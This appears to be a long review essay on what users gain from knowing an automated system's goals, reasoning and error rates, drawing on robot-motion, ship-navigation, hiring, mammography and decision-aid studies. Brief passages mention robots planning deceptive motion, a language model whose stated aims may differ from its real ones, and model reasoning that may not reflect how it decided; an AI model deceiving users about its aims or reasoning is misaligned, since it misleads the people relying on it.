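The planner scores a movement by averaging the probability that its model assigns to the true goal along the path, giving more weight to the early part. It then bends the path to raise the score. With two possible goals, the score can keep rising as the path swings wider, because the model includes no other goals. A person who saw the arm swing far to the side would be more likely to suspect a fault than to infer the goal.

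Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could become, and tested seven limits by showing 297 people videos of a moving dot. Participants stopped the video once they thought they knew which goal the dot was heading for. Their scores for speed and accuracy rose as the limit was loosened to a moderate level, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the widest path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

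A robot could also use such a model to mislead. A planner that can find a path suggesting the correct cup can also find one suggesting the wrong cup, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the method to deception. Legible motion is informative only if the robot's designers want it to be. A language model's stated aims may likewise not be its real ones.

### Experiments that vary goal information

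The cleanest experiments change only what people can learn about a robot's goal and keep its abilities the same. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people steer a robot arm with a joystick. Software used the joystick input and a camera to infer which object the person wanted, and blended its own movements with theirs. When it inferred the wrong object, the arm pulled away from where the person was steering, and they had to guess why.

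Each person tried the arm without help, with help but no feedback, and with help and each of four kinds of feedback. Two kinds gave only the inferred goal, as a box around the object on a screen or as its spoken name. The other two also gave the alternatives and a confidence figure for each. The controller was the same in every condition with help.

With feedback, the inferred goal matched the person's real goal more closely, and people made fewer corrections. This makes sense because people can correct the arm at once if they see a box around the wrong object, and can steer less hard if the box is around the right one. The alternatives and confidence figures did not consistently improve the match or people's trust further.

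Preferences depended on the task. For putting groceries on shelves, 13 of the 25 participants liked the full visual display best and 6 preferred the single box. For sorting recycling from a cluttered table, 12 preferred the single box and 4 the full display. All participants had practised with every kind of feedback beforehand, so the results may not apply to someone who meets the robot for the first time.

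Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, tested people who had much less preparation. In an online study, they showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. The robot was about to turn, pass someone, start moving or deal with a pedestrian at a crossing. The videos differed in whether and how the robot signalled its next action.

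| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or bowing | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

The figures for text and speech are less impressive than they look, because participants mostly had to read and remember. For example, the text was "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left". A person in the street who knows where the robot is going must still decide whether to step aside, which Cohen and colleagues did not test.

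Without a signal, participants were right 14% of the time, no better than guessing among six possible answers. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, so they did not seem to realise how little they knew. Body movement tripled accuracy but slightly lowered confidence, to about 4.2. Goal information may therefore be most useful to people who would not think to ask for it.

Trust in the robot to move safely did not differ significantly between the signals. It was about 4.5 out of 7 with no signal and just over 5 with text or speech. This doesn't necessarily count against the signals, because the aim is not to increase trust.

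The crossing resembles a problem in automated driving, where a pedestrian cannot exchange glances with a driver. Cohen and colleagues note that designers of automated vehicles have tried similar signals to show that a car will yield or is about to start. A video is a weak test of such signals because the viewer only has to watch the robot and is in no danger if she is wrong.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour, so they could start only once they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion, and motion that merely reached the cup without hitting anything.

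When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference, since a straight reach was already clear.

The time saved did not make the whole task significantly faster. Some participants identified the cup early but hesitated and looked back at the robot to check their guess. Trust ratings also didn't differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, though 12 of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall. With so few people, the experiment could have missed modest effects on task time and trust.

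Participants also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the straight one, although it was less direct. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people mistook motion that made the task easier for motion they would have expected. They then asked 16 other people, without a task, to imagine the movement before watching it, and about 70% of the choices went to the straight motion. Asking users after a task whether a robot behaved as expected may therefore mostly measure how well the task went.

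An earlier online comparison by Dragan and Srinivasa, with 432 people, found a smaller benefit. Legible motion averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for predictable motion and about 2.5 expected from random guessing. The kind of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. People also disagreed about what an efficient reach looks like. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected the robot to reach for an object, they got five different answers. One person thought the robot's hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object. A planner that assumes a single idea of efficiency will therefore suit some observers better than others.

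Knowing the goals of software agents may also help people understand them. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, cite work in which people preferred explanations of virtual agents that were about the agents' beliefs and goals. People in the tea experiment had good reason to prefer legible motion, but preference is weak evidence of understanding because someone could also prefer an explanation for being short and sounding human.

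### Does it help if a system professes honesty or fairness?

A software agent can also make claims about its principles, and these claims bear on whether the user thinks it is on her side. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such claims on 160 people, in four groups of 40. In each of 15 rounds, participants estimated the calories in a photographed dish by choosing from four answers. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and explanation, said whether they thought the assistant could do better than they could, and chose between its answer and their own. The assistant was right in 11 rounds.

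The baseline group saw the assistant's data source, a calorie total and the assistant's answer. The other groups' explanations also opened with a principle. In the "honesty" version, the assistant said it valued honesty, then described its uncertainty and what its confidence figure meant. In the "transparency" version, it described how it had matched the photograph to a similar dish. In the "fairness" version, it disclosed possible bias. For an Indian curry, it explained that only Western annotators, none of them chefs, had labelled the ingredients.

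Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when a participant's belief, choice and results all agreed. For example, a participant might believe that the assistant was better and choose its answer, and that answer was at least as close to the truth as their own. The fairness group did best by this measure. The last column below also counts rounds in which people acted against their stated belief but chose an answer at least as good as the other.

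| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Better or equally good answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 77.0% |

The fairness group scored 13 points higher than the baseline group on appropriate trust, but less than 3 points higher on choosing well. Openness about bias mainly brought people's choices into line with their beliefs and did little to improve the choices. Participants in the fairness group also overtrusted the assistant in 8.8% of rounds, compared with 5.0% in the baseline group, although this difference was not statistically significant.

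Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that disclosing bias worked by increasing trust. One participant reasoned that an assistant admitting to biased data was more trustworthy than their own common sense.

Only the honesty explanations significantly raised the trust people reported, by about 8 points on a 0-to-100 scale in rounds where the assistant was wrong and about 3 where it was right. One participant explained that the assistant "mostly talks about being honest" and seemed honest. Yet the people who saw these explanations chose no better than the baseline group. This is a concern for anyone who wants to judge an assistant by its professed values, because any developer can add a sentence about honesty.

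The experiment can't show how much the assistant's stated principles mattered, because the explanations also differed in content. A user who is told that no chef labelled the curry has a specific reason to doubt the answer, whether or not the assistant claims to be fair. The three longer explanations were also more than twice as long as the baseline one.

### The missing comparison

All four groups in the calorie study knew what the assistant was for, as is common in research on decision aids. In the experiments on the robotic mule and the agent that planned routes for unmanned vehicles, even the sparsest display included the agent's current goal or proposed plan. Researchers then measured the effect of adding the agent's reasons, predictions or uncertainty to the display.

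A practical reason for this is that a group that didn't know the proposed action would have nothing to accept or reject. Robots are easier to study because they move whether or not anyone knows where they are going.

When every participant in an experiment is told the system's goal, other information can look less useful than it would be alone. Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second signal to a robot's text or speech did not improve predictions. If they had put text on the robot in every video, they would probably have concluded that lights don't help, although lights alone raised accuracy from 14% to 58%. Similarly, an experiment that shows everyone the plan may find that reasons add little, even if either would have been enough alone.

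The robot experiments fill only part of this gap, because they varied the current goal and kept the designer's purpose the same for everyone. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), for example, people walked around a room with a robot that behaved in three different ways, but they all learned beforehand that it would be heading for goals of its own. To measure the effect of knowing the designer's purpose, researchers could tell only half of a group of navigators that an aid was designed for two ships in open water, then see who follows its advice in a crowded harbour.

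## What do users gain from seeing how a system decides?

A navigator who knows the purpose of a turn may still want to know why the aid chose it over the alternative. She can learn this from information about the aid's mechanism, but the displays that experimenters have called "explanations" contain quite different kinds of information.

### Variables, weights, reasons and data

In the earlier example, Caskade added up penalties for closeness, straying from the course and breaking the regulations. The total was 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.1 for the right turn and 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.6 for the left, so it recommended turning right.

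The sparsest form of mechanism information just names the variables. The navigator would learn that Caskade considers the regulations but not the depth of the water, so she has to watch for shallows herself. She still couldn't predict its choices, even if she could estimate the penalties. Suppose she assumed that closeness counted three times as much as each of the other factors. She would calculate

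right: 3 × 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.3

left: 3 × 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.0

and expect a left turn. If she knew that the weights were equal, she would not make this mistake. She could also work out that the aid would switch to left only if closeness counted more than 2.25 times as much as each of the others.

An explanation of a single output shows how the procedure applied to the user's case. For example, "Left would leave more room but break the regulations" identifies the deciding factor, and the user can read it without doing any arithmetic.

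None of this would help if the aid's data were wrong. Suppose it puts the other ship's speed at 12 knots, but the ship has just slowed to 8. The ship will now take longer to get out of the way, so passing behind it is riskier and passing in front is safer. With the correct speed, the closeness penalties might be 1.0 for right and 0 for left. The totals would then be 1.5 for right and 1.4 for left, making left the better turn. The explanation alone would sound as reasonable as before, but a display of the data behind the recommendation would let the navigator catch the outdated speed.

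| Information | What the navigator can do with it | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Notice what the aid ignores | How it trades one factor against another |
| Weights | Predict its choice from the penalties | How it scored this encounter |
| Reason for this output | See which factor decided it | Whether the inputs were right |
| Data behind it | Catch a wrong or outdated input | How the aid used the data |

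The navigator could learn the system's variables and weights ashore, but its reasons and data change with each encounter, so she would have to read them as the ships approach each other.

### The collision-avoidance experiments

The first of the two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues tested the sparsest form of transparency. The 72 students learned from their instructions which factors Caskade considered, but not how it combined them. They worked online for about 45 minutes and went through 40 encounters. Of these, 32 called for a turn, and the aid was right in 87.5% of them. In the other eight, it correctly recommended staying on course. After each encounter, the students saw a score for distance, efficiency and rule-following.

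Every student received this information, so the experiment had no control group. Pharmer and colleagues instead compared the results with those of an earlier study, Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*. By their account, the earlier students followed the aid 71% of the time, though it was right 87% of the time. The students had learned to pass behind the other ship, which usually means turning right, and were reluctant to turn left when the aid recommended it.

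| Share of advice followed | Earlier study | Experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 71% | 76% |
| Advice to turn | 66% | 72% |
| Advice to turn left | 48% or 63% | 61% |
| Wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

Pharmer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to left turns. They argue that students who knew the aid had taken the regulations into account could accept that it sometimes had good reason to override them. But the paper gives two figures for how often the earlier students followed left-turn advice. Compliance was 13 points higher than the 48% in the results section, but no higher than the 63% in the introduction. The figures may come from different experiments, since the earlier paper reported two.

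The evidence on safety is no clearer. Following the aid was safer than rejecting it: students who followed correct advice to turn passed the other ship at an average of 60.7 pixels on the screen, compared with 32.1 for those who rejected it. Students who followed the aid more often also scored better overall (a correlation of .62). But the paper is inconsistent on whether students in this study steered more safely than those in the earlier one. According to its results section, they did, because those who rejected advice stayed farther from the other ship than in the earlier study. According to its general discussion, distances were equivalent, perhaps because the aid was only slightly better than an unaided student.

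Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the instructions worked, because the algorithm had also changed. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the earlier aid based its recommendations only on safety and efficiency. Such an aid recommends turning left whenever doing so gives a net gain in room and time, however small. With a penalty for breaking the regulations, it recommends left only when the gain outweighs the breach. Students might therefore have followed the new aid's left-turn advice more often because the advice was better, even without being told about the regulations.

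The scoring changed too. *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), the first report of the experiment, describes adding incentives along with the new variable, which gave students their own reason to care about the regulations. The variable may not even have been new, since the aid in the second experiment by Wickens and colleagues already took account of efficiency and the rules, according to their abstract. A clean test would give all students the same aid and scoring, and tell only half of them about the regulations.

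The students in the new experiment were hardly able to tell good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.1. They therefore chose the better direction in about

0.875 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.32 = 0.67

of the encounters that called for a turn. If they had accepted everything, they would have been right 87.5% of the time. Their main problem was underreliance, so any information that made them more agreeable would have improved their results, whether or not they understood it.

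In the second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told all 56 students which three factors the aid considered and added, for half of them, a percentage showing its confidence in each recommendation. The aid was less reliable this time. It was right on 24 of the 32 encounters that called for a turn (75%) and made more errors where the two directions were hard to tell apart.

| Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice followed, both groups |
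|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students followed advice. Students who saw them followed 75.3% of the advice, and the others followed 72.2%. For wrong advice the rates were 60.6% and 51.3%, so if anything the figures made students less likely to catch an error. Distances and trust ratings didn't differ significantly either. But with only about 28 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the Bayesian analysis of wrong advice, no difference was only about twice as likely as a difference.

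The display was also a weak test of the idea, because the aid's accuracy varied by 41 points between hard and easy encounters while the confidence it showed varied by 15 at most. A student who saw "78%" couldn't know that advice with that label was never wrong. Students followed less advice as the encounters got harder, though half of them never saw a confidence figure. They had probably learned from their scores that the aid was less accurate when the choice was close.

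Another result makes the safety measure hard to interpret. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at a distance of about 57 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The advice may have been wrong mainly because it meant a long detour or broke the rules, in which case a student who caught the aid's error would look less safe.

Pharmer and colleagues found the null result surprising because a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) had found that transparency generally helps. Transparency made people working with automation more accurate and faster, and increased their situation awareness and dependence on the system. Pharmer and colleagues call the effect on accuracy large in one place and small to medium in another, so its size is unclear. The meta-analysis also combined displays of raw data, confidence ratings and instructions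 about algorithms, so its average could be favourable even if one of these had no effect.

### The same information with and without a recommendation

People could use a display that shows how an aid scored each option to make the decision themselves. A designer might therefore leave out the aid's recommendation, hoping people would think harder without it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions.

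Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot it. The weights of these factors changed from mission to mission, and all three groups could see them. Traffic and other conditions along the route could also slow a vehicle, increase its fuel use or make it easier to spot. One group had only the map and these figures. A second group also had bars showing the system's final score for each vehicle on each factor. The third group could see how the system had arrived at each score, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account.

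Every participant completed half of the missions with a recommendation and half without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. When one was wrong, the system had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the bars showed the same mistake.

Students who had both a recommendation and the additional information chose the better vehicle 91% of the time, compared with roughly 86% for those who had a recommendation without the information. Students who had the information but no recommendation chose correctly 86% of the time, which was not significantly better than students who had only the map. The information therefore seemed to improve decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

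That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the gain was significant only with a recommendation, but the gains with and without one did not differ significantly from each other (p = .28). Gegoff and colleagues had planned the separate comparisons in advance to check their earlier findings. The experiment does count against their prediction that the information would help more when people had to decide alone.

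Students seemed to examine the information a little more closely when they had no recommendation. After each choice, they judged whether the system's information was accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. This difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Recommendations raised the accuracy of their choices from 85% to 89%.

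One possible reason is that students with a recommendation only need to check whether the system has made an error that makes its recommendation wrong, instead of combining three pairs of bars with three weights to reach their own answer. Gegoff and colleagues included missions in which the system miscalculated but still recommended the better vehicle, so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they found a flaw.

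Students with only the map made correct decisions fastest, in 14.2 seconds on average. When students had additional information, correct decisions took 15.7 seconds with the fuller display, compared with 19.9 seconds with only the final scores. Students also found the work less demanding with the fuller display, probably because it showed them where to look for errors. If the system had overlooked some traffic, the fuller display had no traffic symbol above the bar, and students could see the gap by comparing it with the map. With only the final score, they had to redo the calculation to discover that the bar was too short.

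When students had recommendations, the information helped them tell right advice from wrong but also made them more inclined to agree with advice in general. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, from the same laboratory, also notes that transparency can have both effects.

### Explanations of machine-learning output

Caskade's formula fits on one line, and the vehicle system's calculations fit on a graph. Many machine-learning models have no formula that a person could follow, so designers use a second program to estimate how much each input raised or lowered a single output. These explanations approximate what the model did and can be incomplete or wrong.

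*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 218 people judged how well six applicants fitted a job in insurance and finance. They read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's rating of the fit as a percentage, and then gave their own. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the algorithm's rating.

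When a rating was too low, the bars in the chart were also too low. One applicant had above-average grades, fluent English and expert Microsoft Office skills, but the chart showed a strong negative effect for grades, a negative effect for English and only a slight positive effect for Office skills. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to compare the chart with the CV and realise that something was wrong.

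Participants noticed the poor ratings to some extent. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by about 27 points when it was wrong and about 15 when it was right. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who didn't, while the charts made no difference when the algorithm was right. The charts did not make participants more surprised by the wrong ratings, but they raised participants' sense of understanding the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

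The effect was small, since the charts explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from wrong ratings. It also came from an exploratory analysis, although Hunsicker and colleagues had noted beforehand that explanations might persuade people without informing them. They suggest that people follow an output merely because an explanation is available. But participants may instead have believed what the bars showed, and bars that make an applicant look weaker than she is are further false evidence against her. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a group that saw charts with no useful content.

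In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations might persuade people. They had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

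On average, each person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times. These counts alone don't show that people were more easily misled than corrected, because someone who starts out right on eight of the twelve cars has about four chances to be misled and only about two to be corrected.

The paper's main argument concerns how clear people found the AI's reasoning. Its statistical model separates three ways in which this perceived clarity was related to harmful switches:

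| Path from perceived clarity to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the result | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, understanding the AI protects people from its errors, but it also makes the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome. People who feel less responsible have less reason to check the AI's work. The two harmful effects outweigh the protective one.

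The experiment supports only part of this account. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not how clear people found the AI, how much they trusted it or whom they held responsible. Participants rated all three after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The explanations had little effect. Their correlations with harmful switches (.105) and helpful ones (.039) were both below the roughly .14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. Multiplying the effect of explanations on perceived clarity (0.192) by the total in the table gives only about 0.03.

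Matschak and colleagues suggest that people record their own answer before they see an explanation, as a safeguard. Participants in this experiment had already given their own answer, but they still abandoned a correct answer for about one car in twelve.

Two other experiments from 2026 had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation, but their accuracy did not. The reported statistics imply that about 27 people took part, so the small drop in accuracy is not meaningful, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

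*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a larger pattern across four ways of presenting advice, which differed in detail and in whether they came with a written explanation. The AI was right 75% of the time. For every extra point of right advice that people followed in one condition compared with another, they overrode about 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. If people had simply agreed more often with everything, the figure would have been 1. The joint accuracy of person and AI still rises in such a case, because right advice is three times as common:

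0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.53 points

Accuracy therefore rose mostly because people had become more compliant.

Explanations don't always make people agree with a system. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), 609 people ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. Most of them could replace their own order with one from an algorithm that had learned from past sales. Some also read about the algorithm's purpose, some saw its calculation step by step as a decision tree, and some got both.

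| Information about the algorithm | Advice followed |
|---|---|
| General description only | 45.2% |
| Purpose | 46.5% |
| Workings | 39.9% |
| Purpose and workings | 35.7% |

People who saw both the algorithm's purpose and its workings followed its advice significantly less than those who saw only a general description. For those who saw only the workings, the drop was of borderline significance (p = .074). Rejecting the algorithm was costly, since only 8.5% of participants earned more than it did. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. Shopkeepers also have particular trouble judging such advice, because even the best order can leave bread unsold on a slow day, so a good recommendation often looks wrong afterwards.

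According to Altintas and colleagues, "why" and "how" explanations first appeared in MYCIN, an early program that recommended treatments for blood infections and could give the reasoning behind its diagnosis. Later researchers mostly hoped that explanations would make people accept more advice, but the findings have long been mixed. Some studies found that explanations had this effect, while Goodwin and colleagues (2013) found that people trusted a forecasting model more when it came with an explanation, but might not move their forecasts any closer to its advice.

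Around 2020 the worry shifted to overreliance. Hunsicker and colleagues cite four studies from 2019 to 2021 in which explanations made people more likely to accept inaccurate recommendations, and others in which explanations helped people recognise them. Even similar tasks have given opposite results. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems with an AI's advice, and those who also got reasons for the advice were more complacent, meaning they monitored the system less well. The paper also describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2020) in which giving reasons for a change of route reduced complacency, but giving both the reasons and the age of the information did not.

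### Why an explanation helps or misleads

An explanation can help users catch an error if it makes a claim they can check. For example, if a chart shows that an applicant's English counted against them, a recruiter who sees from the CV that the applicant is fluent has good reason to doubt the rating. This works only if the recruiter has another source of information, the explanation is visibly wrong when the output is wrong, and the recruiter checks the explanation against that source.

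The navigator with the outdated speed meets the first condition if she can see the other ship slowing down. But "left would break the regulations" is true whatever the ship's speed, so this explanation doesn't help her notice the error. She would need to see the 12-knot figure. How useful an explanation is therefore depends on the kind of error. Users can spot a badly chosen factor from the reason for an output, but they need to see the data to spot a bad input.

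A language model's answer can likewise come with reasons or data. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This may be because a link takes the reader to evidence outside the answer, while an explanation from the same model could repeat its mistake. The model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached the answer.

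An explanation can still influence users who don't check. It can make them feel that they understand, or that a system able to give reasons must be competent. Hunsicker and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an inaccurate system even though its explanation was nonsensical or overly simple. An explanation can also add to the evidence for a wrong answer, as the bars in their own study may have done. People can also go wrong, as in the bread shop, when they understand the procedure well enough to feel that they no longer need it.

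The effort needed to check an explanation partly determines which of these happens. If checking takes as long as doing the task, a sensible user will either do the task herself or take the answer on trust. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites work that treats this as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and finds that explanations reduce overreliance when they are easy to digest. The missing symbols in the vehicle task were easy to spot, and the information improved people's use of advice in that task. The job applicants' charts were simple too, but participants had to look up five features in a CV and decide how much each should count. They also had little to lose if they got it wrong.

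How reliable the system is also matters, because a user who looks for flaws will find some in good advice. Suppose an explanation leads her to reject a fraction f of the wrong answers and a fraction g of the right ones, where there are only two options. If the system is right 75% of the time, she does better than by accepting everything only when

0.25 × f > 0.75 × g

so f must be more than three times g. Suppose she rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. She will then be correct in 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 82.5% of cases. If she rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, she will be correct in only 67.5%, although she can still tell them apart to some extent.

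With Caskade's 87.5% reliability in the first ship experiment, f would have to be more than seven times g. With the car-price AI, which was right half the time, f would only need to be larger than g. The same explanation could therefore make one system's users better off and another's worse off, even if it improved both groups' judgement equally. Persuading students to trust Caskade more would have made them steer better on average, but persuading people to trust the car-price AI more would not have helped them unless they could tell which of its answers were wrong.

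## What happens when users are told how often a system is wrong?

The value of an explanation depends on how reliable the system is, so it seems sensible to tell users its error rate. That rate can help a navigator decide how much checking is worth her time. Suppose that checking an aid's recommendation takes a minute and catches 80% of the wrong ones. She then spends about six minutes for each error she catches if the aid is wrong one time in five, and about two hours if it is wrong one time in a hundred.

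Users can't tell from a system's overall error rate which recommendations to check, and the rate can mislead them about the particular recommendations they are considering. It doesn't show what type of error the system makes, how common the thing it looks for is, or whether the errors cluster in certain cases.

### What a single figure leaves out

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, had people search for cancer in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained one. A simulated aid drew a red box around anything suspicious, and in one version it marked 10 of the 12 cancers (83%).

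Someone who hears "83%" may well assume that a box probably shows a cancer. But the aid also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms, and in one mammogram with cancer it boxed the wrong area. The share of boxes that marked a cancer was therefore

10 / (10 + 1 + 47) = 17%

A missing box was much more informative. The aid left 142 mammograms unmarked, and 141 of them were healthy.

We can accurately describe this one aid with five different percentages. The hit rate and correct rejection rate in the table are the aid's, not the user's.

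| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate: cancers that the aid marks | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Correct rejection rate: healthy mammograms that it leaves unmarked | 141 of 188 | 75% |
| Overall accuracy: mammograms that it handles correctly | 151 of 200 | 76% |
| Positive predictive value: boxes that mark a cancer | 10 of 58 | 17% |
| Negative predictive value: unmarked mammograms that are healthy | 141 of 142 | 99% |

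Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary box equal weight. An aid that never drew a box would classify 188 of the 200 mammograms correctly, or 94%, but would miss every cancer.

The type of error also affects how people respond. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that trust helped to explain how an aid's false-alarm rate affected people's readiness to act on its alarms. It found evidence against trust playing a similar role in how the aid's miss rate affected their readiness to do nothing while it was silent. People could therefore behave quite differently with two aids that have the same overall error rate.

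The predictive values depend on how common cancer is. If the aid performed just as well on each kind of mammogram but half of the mammograms contained a cancer, about 71% of its boxes would be right. If only one in a hundred did, about 3% would be right. Kunar and colleagues note that cancer is rarer in real screening than in their task, so a radiologist with this aid would see an even larger share of false boxes.

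Errors can also cluster in one type of case. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a face-recognition system that judged whether two photographs showed the same man. It judged 93% of the pairs correctly. Half of the pairs came from a set of Arab faces and half from a set of white faces, but 11 of the system's 14 errors were on the Arab faces, giving error rates of about 11% for the Arab set and 3% for the white set. A border guard who knew only the overall error rate of 7% would trust the system too little when it judged white travellers and too much when it judged Arab ones.

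### Telling people how many cancers an aid marks

Kunar and colleagues tested 645 people online, in a task designed for people without medical training. Six groups of about 100 had an aid that marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. Two groups used each aid, and only one of them was told the percentage beforehand. Everyone with an aid knew that it could mark healthy tissue or miss a cancer. A seventh group, of 44 people, had no aid.

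The people who knew the figure reported cancer in more of the healthy mammograms and were less able to tell mammograms with cancer from those without, which the study calls sensitivity. They missed as many cancers as the people who didn't know it. Disclosure had small effects, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in false alarms and about 1% of the variation in sensitivity. It increased false alarms with the 33% and 67% aids but had no effect on them with the 83% aid.

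Kunar and colleagues suggest that disclosure may have made people trust the aid too much, but they also raise the possibility that people told a low figure used it too little. The second explanation seems more plausible. The first doesn't fit the pattern well, because people told the highest figure should have trusted the aid most, yet that figure had no effect on false alarms.

Even with the worst aid, 141 of the 145 unmarked mammograms were healthy. People who didn't know the aid's hit rate may have taken a missing box as a sign that the mammogram was healthy, and they would usually have been right. People who knew that the aid missed most cancers had a reason to search unmarked mammograms as if they had no aid, and may then have raised false alarms as unaided people do. This explanation is a guess, because Kunar and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought of the aid.

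The disclosed figures also made the aids seem more different than they were. All three drew boxes on the same number of healthy mammograms, so their overall accuracy differed little, at 72.5%, 74.5% and 75.5%. Someone who heard "33%" could easily have concluded that the aid was wrong most of the time.

The people who knew the figures did not do significantly worse on any measure than the group that had no aid, and those with the 83% aid had better sensitivity. Among the people who didn't know the figures, those with the 33% aid made fewer false alarms than the unaided group, and those with either the 33% or the 67% aid were right about a larger share of the cancers they reported. Disclosure therefore seems to have reduced the benefit of having an aid, without leaving people worse off than if they had none. The unaided group was small, though, so the comparison could have missed modest harm.

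### Which figure to give

Kunar and colleagues disclosed the hit rate, the chance of a box when there is a cancer. This is hard to use because the user wants to know the chance of a cancer when she sees a box.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate the problem with an airport scanner. It sounds an alarm for 95% of the bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of those that don't. One bag in a hundred contains a threat. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

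P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%

In 10,000 bags, the scanner would sound an alarm for 95 of the 100 bags that contain threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. People find this calculation difficult. They may not know how common threats are, may ignore that information if they do, or may confuse the chance that a threat sets off an alarm with the chance that an alarm indicates a threat.

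In a study of 60 people, Du and colleagues tested three ways of describing a detector's reliability. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on the screen while also reporting whether a person appeared in photographs from a swarm of drones. They could see only one display at a time, so they had to switch away from the circle to check the photographs. The detector warned of danger when it identified a person and otherwise stayed silent.

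People who knew the detector's overall accuracy or its predictive values relied on it more appropriately and earned higher scores than people who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. Du and colleagues had expected the predictive values to work best, because they give the probability that an alarm or silence is correct, with no further calculation. Overall accuracy is less specific, since it is the same whether or not the detector sounds an alarm, but people can also use it without further calculation.

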